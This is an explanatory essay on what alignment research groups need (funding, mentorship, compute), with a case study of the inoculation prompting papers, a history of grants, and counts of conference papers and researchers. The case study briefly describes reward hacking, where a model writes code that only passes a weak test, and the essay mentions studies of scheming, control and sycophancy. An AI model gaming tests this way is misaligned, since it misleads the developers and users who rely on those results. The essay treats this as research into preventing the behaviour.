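# Funding, mentorship and compute in building alignment research capacity

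## What does a group need to do alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than today's. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, similarly defines it as steering advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which also includes robustness (keeping a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs), the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse. Many counts of researchers, papers and grants cover the wider field, so they overstate how much alignment work there is.

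In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, sets two goals for the work it funds. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which some people would class as safeguards rather than alignment. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The research questions under these goals range from theory to experiment, so groups need different things. A mathematician who works on complexity theory may need little beyond time and good colleagues, while a group that retrains language models needs much more.

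A group's research capacity is how much research of a given quality it can produce in a year with its current people and resources. The easiest way to see what this capacity depends on is to examine what went into a finished project.

### One project, from question to paper

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are flawed, the model picks up the flaws. For example, a coding exercise might ask for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, but test only that it returns 2 for 10. A function that always returns 2 passes the test without actually finding the smallest prime divisor. Models trained on such solutions learn to cheat on tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

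In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the bad solutions in the training data but added a line to each prompt asking for the cheating, for example by telling the model that its code should work only on the provided test. They removed the line when they evaluated the trained model. The idea is that a model that already cheats on request learns little from examples of cheating, so the habit does not spread to ordinary requests. The method worked fairly well. When they fine-tuned a small model only on cheating solutions, two of the four lines they tried led it to write more correct code than it had before training. Lines unrelated to cheating did much worse.

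The paper has eleven authors and lists what each contributed. Three junior researchers built a proof of concept. Nevan Wichers ran the experiments in all four main settings (cheating on code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery in maths answers, abusive replies on Reddit), devised a way to choose the added line, and wrote the first draft. Aram Ebtekar developed a theory of why the method works. Two others advised on ideas and experiments, and four people from Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the research centre Constellation gave guidance throughout. The project therefore drew on both researchers' time and senior guidance. Seven of the eleven were on fellowships, which are funded placements of a few months that pair junior researchers with mentors outside a degree. Two were on Anthropic's own programme and five were on MATS, which runs 12-week cohorts. The author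 list doesn't give hours, so it doesn't show how much of a mentor's week the project took.

Guidance is also hard to see in a finished paper, because the paper presents the reasoning that was kept. In *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant in the project recalls that it began from a different theory. The added line was meant to make the instructions match the behaviour that training rewarded, so that the model would stay obedient. The participant no longer thinks the method works this way. Somebody has to notice when results stop fitting the theory and decide what to drop.

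A group also needs compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models, which usually comes from graphics processors (GPUs). It is commonly rationed and priced in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so two GPUs running for three hours use six GPU-hours. Wichers and colleagues worked mostly with small models, of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and a training run in their coding experiments lasted only about 50 to 200 steps. The expense comes from repetition, because chance alone makes training runs differ and they generally ran each condition at least five times. Testing four inoculating lines, four irrelevant ones and a plain prompt five times each would take 45 runs for one model on one set of data.

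The team also found a way to screen candidate lines without a training run for each. A line that draws more of the bad behaviour out of the model before any training tends to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The method failed in the fifth case, where the model did not follow the line at all. Where it works, a good idea can partly substitute for compute.

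The team could train these models because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, inspect them and alter them. To judge how persuasive the Reddit replies were, the team used a Claude model, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Outside groups reach such models with API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model over the internet. A study can require heavy use of such models. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,414 everyday questions to test models that fine-tuning had corrupted, and sampled at least 50 answers to each. That produced more than 70,000 answers to grade per model, and they spread the grading over three OpenAI models, partly to save resources.

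The inoculation team's list includes no engineer, so the researchers presumably did the engineering themselves, and that work can be substantial. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a machine-learning paper on another subject, is unusually frank about it. The paper reports about 112 productive hours on rented H100 GPUs (an Nvidia data-centre chip) at roughly $3 an hour, and about 190 more hours of idle machines, restarts and failed launches. The whole project cost about $1,220. An engineer who halved the waste would have saved about $290, far less than a salary, but on a project a hundred times the size with proportional waste, the saving would be about $29,000. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an alignment paper from a group with its own H100 cluster, also reports that failed jobs, relaunches and preliminary runs took its compute use well beyond what the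 published results required.

All of this requires funding, which can come from different sources. Wichers and colleagues worked within the Anthropic Fellows Program. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who had the same idea at the same time, relied on grants from three philanthropic funders. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they tested the method on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and repeated the experiments on an open-weight model. The two papers share a name because Daniel Tan suggested it to the other group.

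Questions about the method remained after publication, and follow-up checks use up the same inputs again. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a later check across seven set-ups, found that part of the measured effect may arise simply because the model ties what it learned, including good habits, to the presence of the added line, so all of it fades when the line is removed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the method on models of 6.9 billion parameters whose earlier training data researchers had curated for alignment, and found no measurable interference between the two techniques.

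### What money buys, and how soon

A group with a credit card can rent GPUs or buy API credits within days, though it may take weeks if the purchase goes through a university office or needs a larger quota from the cloud company. Costs vary widely. Owain Evans, research lead at the nonprofit Truthful AI, told Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that the fine-tuning experiments for one paper cost tens of thousands of dollars, "maybe $50,000". GPT-4 was expensive to fine-tune at the time, while Llama 3 was cheap. Evans was estimating from memory, but his figure is about forty times the bill for *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*.

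Funding only partly solves the problem of access to models. A group can pay to use a closed model, but only on its owner's terms, which do not normally include access to the weights. For *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues studied where inside a model misleading hints take effect, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. They had to read and change the model's internal activations while it was answering, which they did with open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. Ordinary API access to a closed model would not have allowed this, however many credits they bought.

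Hiring junior staff takes months because a group has to advertise, interview, and wait for notice periods to end and visas to be approved. Universities admit most doctoral students once a year, and fellowship programmes take people in cohorts.

It takes years to train an experienced supervisor. A doctorate usually takes three to six, and most people do several more years of research before they direct anyone else's. A well-funded group can shorten the wait by hiring a supervisor from another group, but this doesn't increase the number in the field. Recruiting established scientists from neighbouring disciplines does, and UK AISI sorts its research questions by discipline in the hope of attracting them. These scientists already know how to supervise, but they have to learn which alignment problems are worth a student's time, and it is unclear how long that takes.

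### The four settings

Alignment researchers work in AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. The companies have the most compute and the only full access to their own frontier models (the most capable at the time). OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that this puts it in a unique position to do work that depends on either, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. It also concedes that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any one organisation's plans. OpenAI is describing its own strengths, so its argument should be treated with some caution, though its claim about access is hard to dispute.

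Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Tan and colleagues did their work, can focus on a single subject. They have no undergraduates to teach and can usually hire and buy faster than a university. Their funding is less secure, since many depend on a series of grants. They also mostly pay for closed models like any other customer.

Government institutes have public money and official standing with the companies, but they do not build frontier models, so they depend on the companies for access to unreleased ones. Some institutes do their own research and also fund outside groups. UK AISI lists the paper by Tan and colleagues among its own alignment research because one of them works there. Its Alignment Project gives outside groups grants along with compute and mentorship.

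Universities have students, the widest range of disciplines, and senior researchers with permanent posts who supervise as part of their job. They generally have less compute than AI companies and less access to the newest models.

In practice the settings overlap. The first inoculation paper came from a company, a nonprofit and two fellowship programmes, and the other came from two universities, a nonprofit and a government institute. Zhang and colleagues are mostly at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, with one co-author at Meta. A group that lacks an input can sometimes get it by adding a co-author, if someone senior knows whom to ask.

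### How a university group is built

The principal investigator (PI) is the senior academic who leads a university group, raises its money and supervises its students. The PI also teaches, sits on committees and reviews other people's papers. Postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and work on fixed-term contracts, run projects and often do much of the day-to-day supervision. Doctoral students do a large share of the experiments.

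Grants pay for most of the people and equipment. The university charges overheads for buildings, administration and other shared costs, either out of each grant or on top of it. Rates differ widely between countries and funders. At a hypothetical rate of 50% of direct research costs, a $300,000 grant that includes overheads leaves $200,000 for research. Grants also carry conditions. Money for equipment often cannot be spent on salaries, and a three-year grant does not cover a five-year doctorate, so a PI usually has to combine several grants.

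The acknowledgements in Gupta and colleagues' paper show how many sources of support one project can combine. The five authors thank seven funders: two German public programmes, one Canadian one, the philanthropic bodies Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Hector Fellow Academy, which supports one of the five through a fellowship. For compute and other resources, they thank five more sources, including Canada's national research computing alliance, a Swiss compute grant and the corporate sponsors of an institute in Toronto. The authors work in four countries, so no single PI had to win all of this support, but somebody had to apply for most of it and report on it afterwards. The authors also thank two pieces of software, an AI writing tutor that at least two of them helped to build and a program that handled administration, which is a small hint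 that they were short of time for writing and administration.

If a funder doubles such a group's budget, the group can have twice the compute within weeks and perhaps twice the students after the next admissions round, but the PI must divide the same working hours among twice as many people. Economists and funders use the term "absorptive capacity" for how much new money, or how many new people, a group or field can take in before the quality of the added research falls. The PI's hours may set that limit. But in a group whose students spend their days waiting for GPUs, money for compute alone would raise output almost at once.

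## How has alignment research grown in universities?

Alignment research entered universities through small grants to academics who already had posts. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied $1,186,000 of that $7 million. The grants averaged about $190,000 a team, roughly enough to fund one doctoral student.

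Three of the teams worked on ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing them. Another, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others studied the economic effects of AI or human control over weapons. Only part of this first programme went to alignment, and the same is true of most later programmes.

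The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley followed a year later. Open Philanthropy made the founding grant in August 2016, and both it and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) give the amount as $5,555,550 over five years. CHAI's leader, Stuart Russell, had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money.

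Money was a constraint in this case only because a senior professor was ready to start a centre, with collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar standing who was as focused on the risks it cared about, so more funding could hardly have produced a second centre of the same kind.

### Students, then public money

The same funder next paid for students directly. Between 2018 and 2022 it chose five classes of doctoral fellows in machine learning. The first had seven students, who received $1,245,000 in total (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). The next four had eight, ten, four and eleven, bringing the total to 40 students and about $8.7 million. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists the terms as up to five years of support, with a $40,000 annual stipend, tuition, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment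 and other costs.

Applications to Open Philanthropy's fellowship rose from just over 180 in 2018 to 397 in 2021, when it accepted one in a hundred. It is hard to know how many of the rejected applicants would have done good alignment research. Fellows could choose their own topics. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, known for the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker, and a student who modelled how people acquire language.

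The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding work in this area with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals with a planned budget of $20 million over two years for about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. The call's examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment, but most of the first-round money went to other topics. NSF describes 11 projects worth $10.9 million, many of them about self-driving cars, robots or power grids. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were plainly about generative models.

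### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

Later funders were more interested in language models. In February 2025 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects on testing and evaluating them (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The $10 million programme averaged about $370,000 a project and also offered compute from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI. In November Schmidt Sciences made 28 scholars eligible for more than $18 million in fellowships, but safer AI was only one of several subjects (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

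Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call came closer to alignment. Its first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment in frontier systems, according to *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Oregon State University's notice to its own researchers. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) lists smaller grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more. These amounts come from a grant-listing site, so they are less certain than the others here.

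The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the only one of these programmes devoted to alignment by name. It has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 applications, and the project funded 60, spread over eight countries according to the UK government. Some grants went to established academics from other disciplines, including economists at Yale and MIT who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Others went outside universities, for example to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

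In February 2026, the government expected a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

New York State took a different approach in November 2026 with a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Keswani (2026) reports in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* that Wing, of Columbia University, will help to lead it for an interim period. The centre brings together more than 80 researchers, but according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), they will stay at their home institutions and use the state's shared supercomputers. They may gain compute and colleagues, but they were already researchers,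 so counting them as new capacity would overstate the field's growth.

Student societies are harder to trace, because they seldom receive large grants or publish under their own names. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team started in 2022, and MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge have similar groups. These societies mostly run reading groups and introductory courses, so their effect on research would show up later, in who applies for doctorates and fellowships.

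### What the conference papers show

Grant totals are a poor guide to how much research the grants produced. In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class.

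| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences' rapid growth explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have had about 40 of them instead of 999.

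Classifier errors could explain the rise in safety papers only if they had become much more common. The team adjusted the prompt until the labels seemed fair and published the classifier's reasoning for every paper, which is useful but doesn't measure the error rate. However, even if all nine papers labelled as safety in 2019 were mistakes, the classifier would have mislabelled 0.3% of papers that year, and the same rate in 2026 would produce only about 40 false positives.

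That could happen if authors changed how they describe their work. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the sharpest jump in the table came in 2024. By then, researchers studying how language models fail had good reason to mention safety in their abstracts. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post, notes that safety concerns are part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts will count some of these even if the experiments would have been the same under a different description. Some of the growth is probably relabelling, but we can't tell how much from the data. Having people read the methods sections of a random sample of papers from each year, without the titles and abstracts, would help.

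The measured growth also depends heavily on how safety is defined and which publications are counted. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition, which covers research on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real-world conditions. Across a very large body of literature, ETO estimates that about 45,000 such articles were published from 2018 to 2023. Output grew 312%, or roughly fourfold, over that period, while safety papers at the three conferences increased elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research in ETO's count, because the rest of AI was growing too.

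Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two largely separate tracks within it, one on deceptive systems and existential risk and the other on present harms and social bias. The conference classification puts most of the second track in its ethics class, so counting both tracks as alignment would give a larger total.

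### Who writes the papers

The team also searched the papers' front matter and acknowledgments for the names of known safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a verified link.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. These organisations were publishing far more than before, but papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804 and accounted for about 85% of the growth.

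The figure of 150 is a lower bound. The search matches only the organisations on its list, so a professor who has worked on alignment for years counts as an outsider if their group isn't listed. It also covers only first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgments, so it can miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. It also failed to retrieve 45 of the 999 papers for 2026, mostly because their titles had changed. Correcting for the missed affiliations would raise the figure only slightly, from 150 to about 167. Gaps in the list could have a larger effect, but their size is unknown.

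Many of the other 804 papers presumably came from ordinary university groups, where a PI could offer senior guidance. Because the link is missing, it is unclear whether those PIs know much about alignment.

MATS seems to have led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's total is somewhat too high, because the classifier credited it with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Counting every affiliated author puts the companies ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Company researchers evidently co-author and mentor many papers that other groups lead.

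Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. They credit the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and FLI in 8. This comparison leaves out public agencies, which may have funded much of the work that has no link to a safety organisation.

Some of that unlinked work probably comes from China too. In ETO's data, 30% of safety articles had an author at an American organisation, 18% at a European one and 12% at a Chinese one. By country, China came second to the United States, followed by the UK, Germany and Canada. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the fifth-largest producer of safety articles and the only one in the top ten outside the United States. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, China's share was 18%, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also ranked in the top ten. China's actual share is probably higher, since the data omit articles published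 only in Chinese.

### Counting people instead

Another measure of the field is its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount spread over several people. Two headcounts by the same author put technical AI safety at about 300 FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as policy research, grew from about 100 to about 500.

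The author estimated the 2025 figure by searching for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, looking at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and making an informed guess for each. The guesses can be far off. The earlier headcount listed 25 people at CHAI and the later one listed 10, but a CHAI researcher who read it thought the right number was about 18.

The two totals behind the doubling also cover slightly different groups. The 2022 total (277 before rounding, with a range of 99 to 558) included 80 people outside the listed organisations, some independent and some in academia. The 2025 list has no row for such people. The count within listed organisations therefore tripled, from about 200 to 600, but part of that increase came from a more thorough search. The Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs) and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison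 (10) both existed by 2020 but appear only in the later count.

The headcount is weakest for academics. University groups account for roughly 130 of the 620 FTEs in one version of the 2025 list, or about a fifth. Mila is missing, despite coming second in the conference data. The only Chinese university group on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. The CHAI researcher objected that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics who do the same work under another name. The author agreed that such people were missing.

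The list also suggests that new university groups have been rare. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 FTEs, of which only eight are at universities. The rest are mainly at nonprofits, start-ups and government bodies, including 50 at UK AISI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, as did an alignment group at New York University whose leader, Sam Bowman, had moved to Anthropic.

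Between 2022 and 2025 the headcount doubled, but safety papers at conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The people in the headcount can't have become eight times as productive. They may have begun to submit more of their work to conferences, and relabelling probably contributed. But many of the additional papers must have come from people outside the headcount, most of them likely in existing university groups that turned to safety. Groups can make that change without a new centre, and much faster than universities can train new supervisors.

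### Which problems the growth has reached

Adversarial robustness, or robustness to hostile inputs, was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Over all years, interpretability has 657 papers and alignment training (methods for teaching models the intended behaviour) has 457, together almost half the total. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards make up roughly another third.

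Some of the problems that matter most for highly capable systems have very few papers. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, is fairly well covered, with 164 papers. Scheming and deception have 34. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, has nine. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, have five.

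Those low figures partly reflect how the team counted. Each paper received just one topic, so a study of how to monitor a scheming model might count only under monitoring. More importantly, a lot of safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study that found fewer than 20 alignment preprints and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. The conference classification has only 48 safety papers for 2022. The larger figure combines quite different kinds of work, and forum posts had grown much faster than preprints.

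A conference paper takes months to prepare and review. University researchers have more reason than most to do this, because hiring and promotion depend on publications, while researchers at companies and nonprofits can just post their results. *You should go to ML conferences* offers a guess that conferences have two or three times as much safety work relevant to today's kind of AI as LessWrong does, although it is harder to find among the other papers. The classification is meant to show how safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not to cover the whole field. It doesn't score papers by their relevance to extreme risks, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed. A funder who wants more research on control would have to look beyond the 999 papers from 2026 to find out who is already doing it.

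## Does more funding by itself produce more alignment research?

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now commits about twice that in an average week. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and, if the year goes to plan, more than $1 billion for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Alignment gets only part of this money, which also covers other technical safety work, security, and the recruitment and training of newcomers. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025 total higher, at over $400 million, probably because it counts more kinds of work. Its best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

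One argument that money is enough is that it can buy nearly everything a group lacks. A group can rent GPUs, offer a salary high enough to attract a professor from another discipline or an engineer from an AI company, and use a grant to pay someone else to teach so that a PI has more time for research. Groups know what they are short of, so a generous funder can let them choose what to spend the money on. The conference papers also suggest that many existing university groups could do safety research if they had a reason to. Over a longer period, steady funding also pays for training new supervisors.

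The opposing view is that few people can direct good alignment research and their number can't rise quickly, so extra money raises their pay, moves them between organisations, or supports junior researchers whom nobody has time to guide. Funders also lack people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "no philanthropic field this young, with this little absorptive capacity" has ever successfully handled so large an influx of money.

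Both sides can agree that GPUs are easy to buy and that supervisors take years to train. They disagree about how many people outside the field could soon lead alignment work if somebody paid them, and about how much other things can replace an experienced supervisor.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose a group has enough students for four projects, enough supervision for six and enough compute for three. If every project needs a full share of each, the smallest number sets the limit:

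projects = min(students, supervision, compute) = min(4, 6, 3) = 3

Suppose a group has four students, each with their own project, and enough supervision for six projects but enough compute for only three. One student is already waiting for GPUs. If a grant pays for four more students, the group can still run only three projects, and five students are waiting. If the group then buys compute for eight projects, it can run six, because it has no supervision for the other two. More students or GPUs won't let it run more projects until it finds another supervisor.

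In practice, inputs can partly replace one another. Wichers and colleagues screened their prompts cheaply and so avoided some training runs. A student with plenty of GPU time can try five designs instead of asking a supervisor which one is best. A simple way to allow for this is to replace the minimum with the harmonic mean:

projects = 3 / (1/students + 1/supervision + 1/compute)

Under this formula a plentiful input makes up for part of a scarce one, but less and less well as the gap widens.

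| Step | Students | Supervision | Compute | Projects with strict limits | Projects with partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Add four students | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Then buy compute | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Then add supervision | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

With partial replacement, the four extra students add 0.8 of a project instead of nothing. Buying the compute first, with no new students, would have raised output from 4.0 to 5.5, so the order of spending still matters. The numbers are invented, and the choice of formula matters more than any of them. If supervision stays at six while everything else becomes unlimited, the ceiling is six projects under strict limits and 18 under the harmonic mean. Much of the disagreement about money is about which formula is closer to the truth.

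The example is unfair to the view that money is enough, because the funder required the first grant to be spent on students. A group that was free to choose would have bought GPUs. But the example is also too generous to that view, because a supervisor who has eight students and time for only six projects will seldom turn two students away. More likely, all eight get less attention and the group publishes more papers of lower quality, a decline that a funder who counts papers would not notice.

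### When other sciences got more money

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that when the US government spends more on research in other sciences, a significant part of the increase goes into higher wages. Most research and development spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers is inelastic, meaning that higher pay brings in few extra people. Using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, Goolsbee found that federal spending raised scientists' pay, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

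Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If the usual estimate is that a budget increase produces 100 extra units of research, the true figure would be about 67 to 77, so most of the expected research still gets done. The higher wages also lead firms that receive no federal money to do less research.

The result probably applies best to senior alignment researchers, because they are few and several employers want them. It applies poorly to compute, because one research group buys too little to change the price of a GPU-hour. It may be too pessimistic for junior staff, because alignment is a small part of machine learning and a modest rise in pay could attract many people from the rest of the field. Goolsbee also counts the lost private research as a drawback, whereas a funder of alignment may be glad to draw an engineer away from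 making models more capable. The funder gains much less by drawing one away from another alignment group.

The best-known case of rapid growth in research funding is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, whose budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* to assess a plan to do the same for the physical sciences. According to a summary by SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science policy, they argue that rapid increases are substantially less effective than steady long-term ones.

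Hiring depends more on the budget's growth than on its size. A field that expands from 100 posts to 200 over five years has 20 new posts to fill each year, on top of replacements. When the expansion stops, the field has only replacements to hire, even though it spends twice as much as before, and the people who trained during the boom are looking for work. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, the NIH's real spending then fell 6.6% from 2004 to 2007 and was forecast to be 13.4% below its 2004 peak by 2009. Much of the harm fell on young people who had trained as students and postdocs during the boom.

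Freeman and Van Reenen would still lean towards the younger of two equally competent applicants. They argue that research trains the person who does it as well as producing knowledge, and that this training is worth more to someone with a longer career ahead.

The NIH doubling is a single case, with no slower-growing NIH to compare it with. The money did add researchers, but more than later budgets could support. For alignment, this is a warning about growing too fast. The NIH budget doubled over five years, or about 15% a year, while Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and could nearly triple in 2026. Dependence on one funder adds to the risk. Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring.

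Coefficient thinks that AI could transform the world within the next few years, and that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. On that view, a painful contraction in the 2030s matters less than the research done before then. If AI develops more slowly, students who start doctorates now could finish just as the boom ends.

A funder can also try to redirect scientists who already have jobs. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH invited proposals on particular topics. It took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual subject. However, the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost. Switching is probably cheaper in machine learning, where a researcher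 who turns to alignment can often keep the same code, GPUs and students. The cost for an economist or a pure mathematician is harder to estimate.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to recruit people from such disciplines through its Alignment Project. It opened the fund on 30 July 2025 and closed applications on 10 September. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled the first-stage results for 17 September, one week later. The institute assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the strength of the team. Its staff then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

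Money limited the number of grants in this round. The fund started with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. The 60 grants average £450,000, so £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them. OpenAI says its £5.6 million, enough for about 12 average grants, funds more projects that reviewers had already vetted and doesn't change the selection process. Supporting the other 41 shortlisted applicants would have cost about £18 million more at that average, though reviewers may have rejected some of them on merit.

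But the AI Security Institute offered more than money. Alongside grants of £50,000 to £1 million, it could provide cloud computing and API credits for experiments that academics can't usually run, and a researcher who knows alignment and would discuss ideas throughout the project. A conversation every few weeks might be enough to show a professor from another discipline which alignment problems are worth solving. Two hours a month for each of 60 projects would take about three-quarters of one full-time researcher's hours, which is a small addition to £27 million of research.

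The project combined funding, mentorship and compute, so it can't show what funding alone would have achieved. The award figures also don't show how much of the work is new. Some grantees had permanent posts and would have done other research anyway. Their grants paid for a change of subject, and perhaps some assistants, whereas a grant to a new group would have paid for research that nobody was doing before.

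The project's site gives no reason why the second round, which the institute had promised for summer 2026, became unlikely. A lack of money, staff or good applicants would each explain the change, as would new priorities, so the change doesn't show what limits alignment research. It is also too early to judge the first round by its research, because the grants date only from February 2026.

### Resolution's grant

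Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have since started a nonprofit called Resolution, originally Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit. Resolution aims to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to have AI systems do much of the work.

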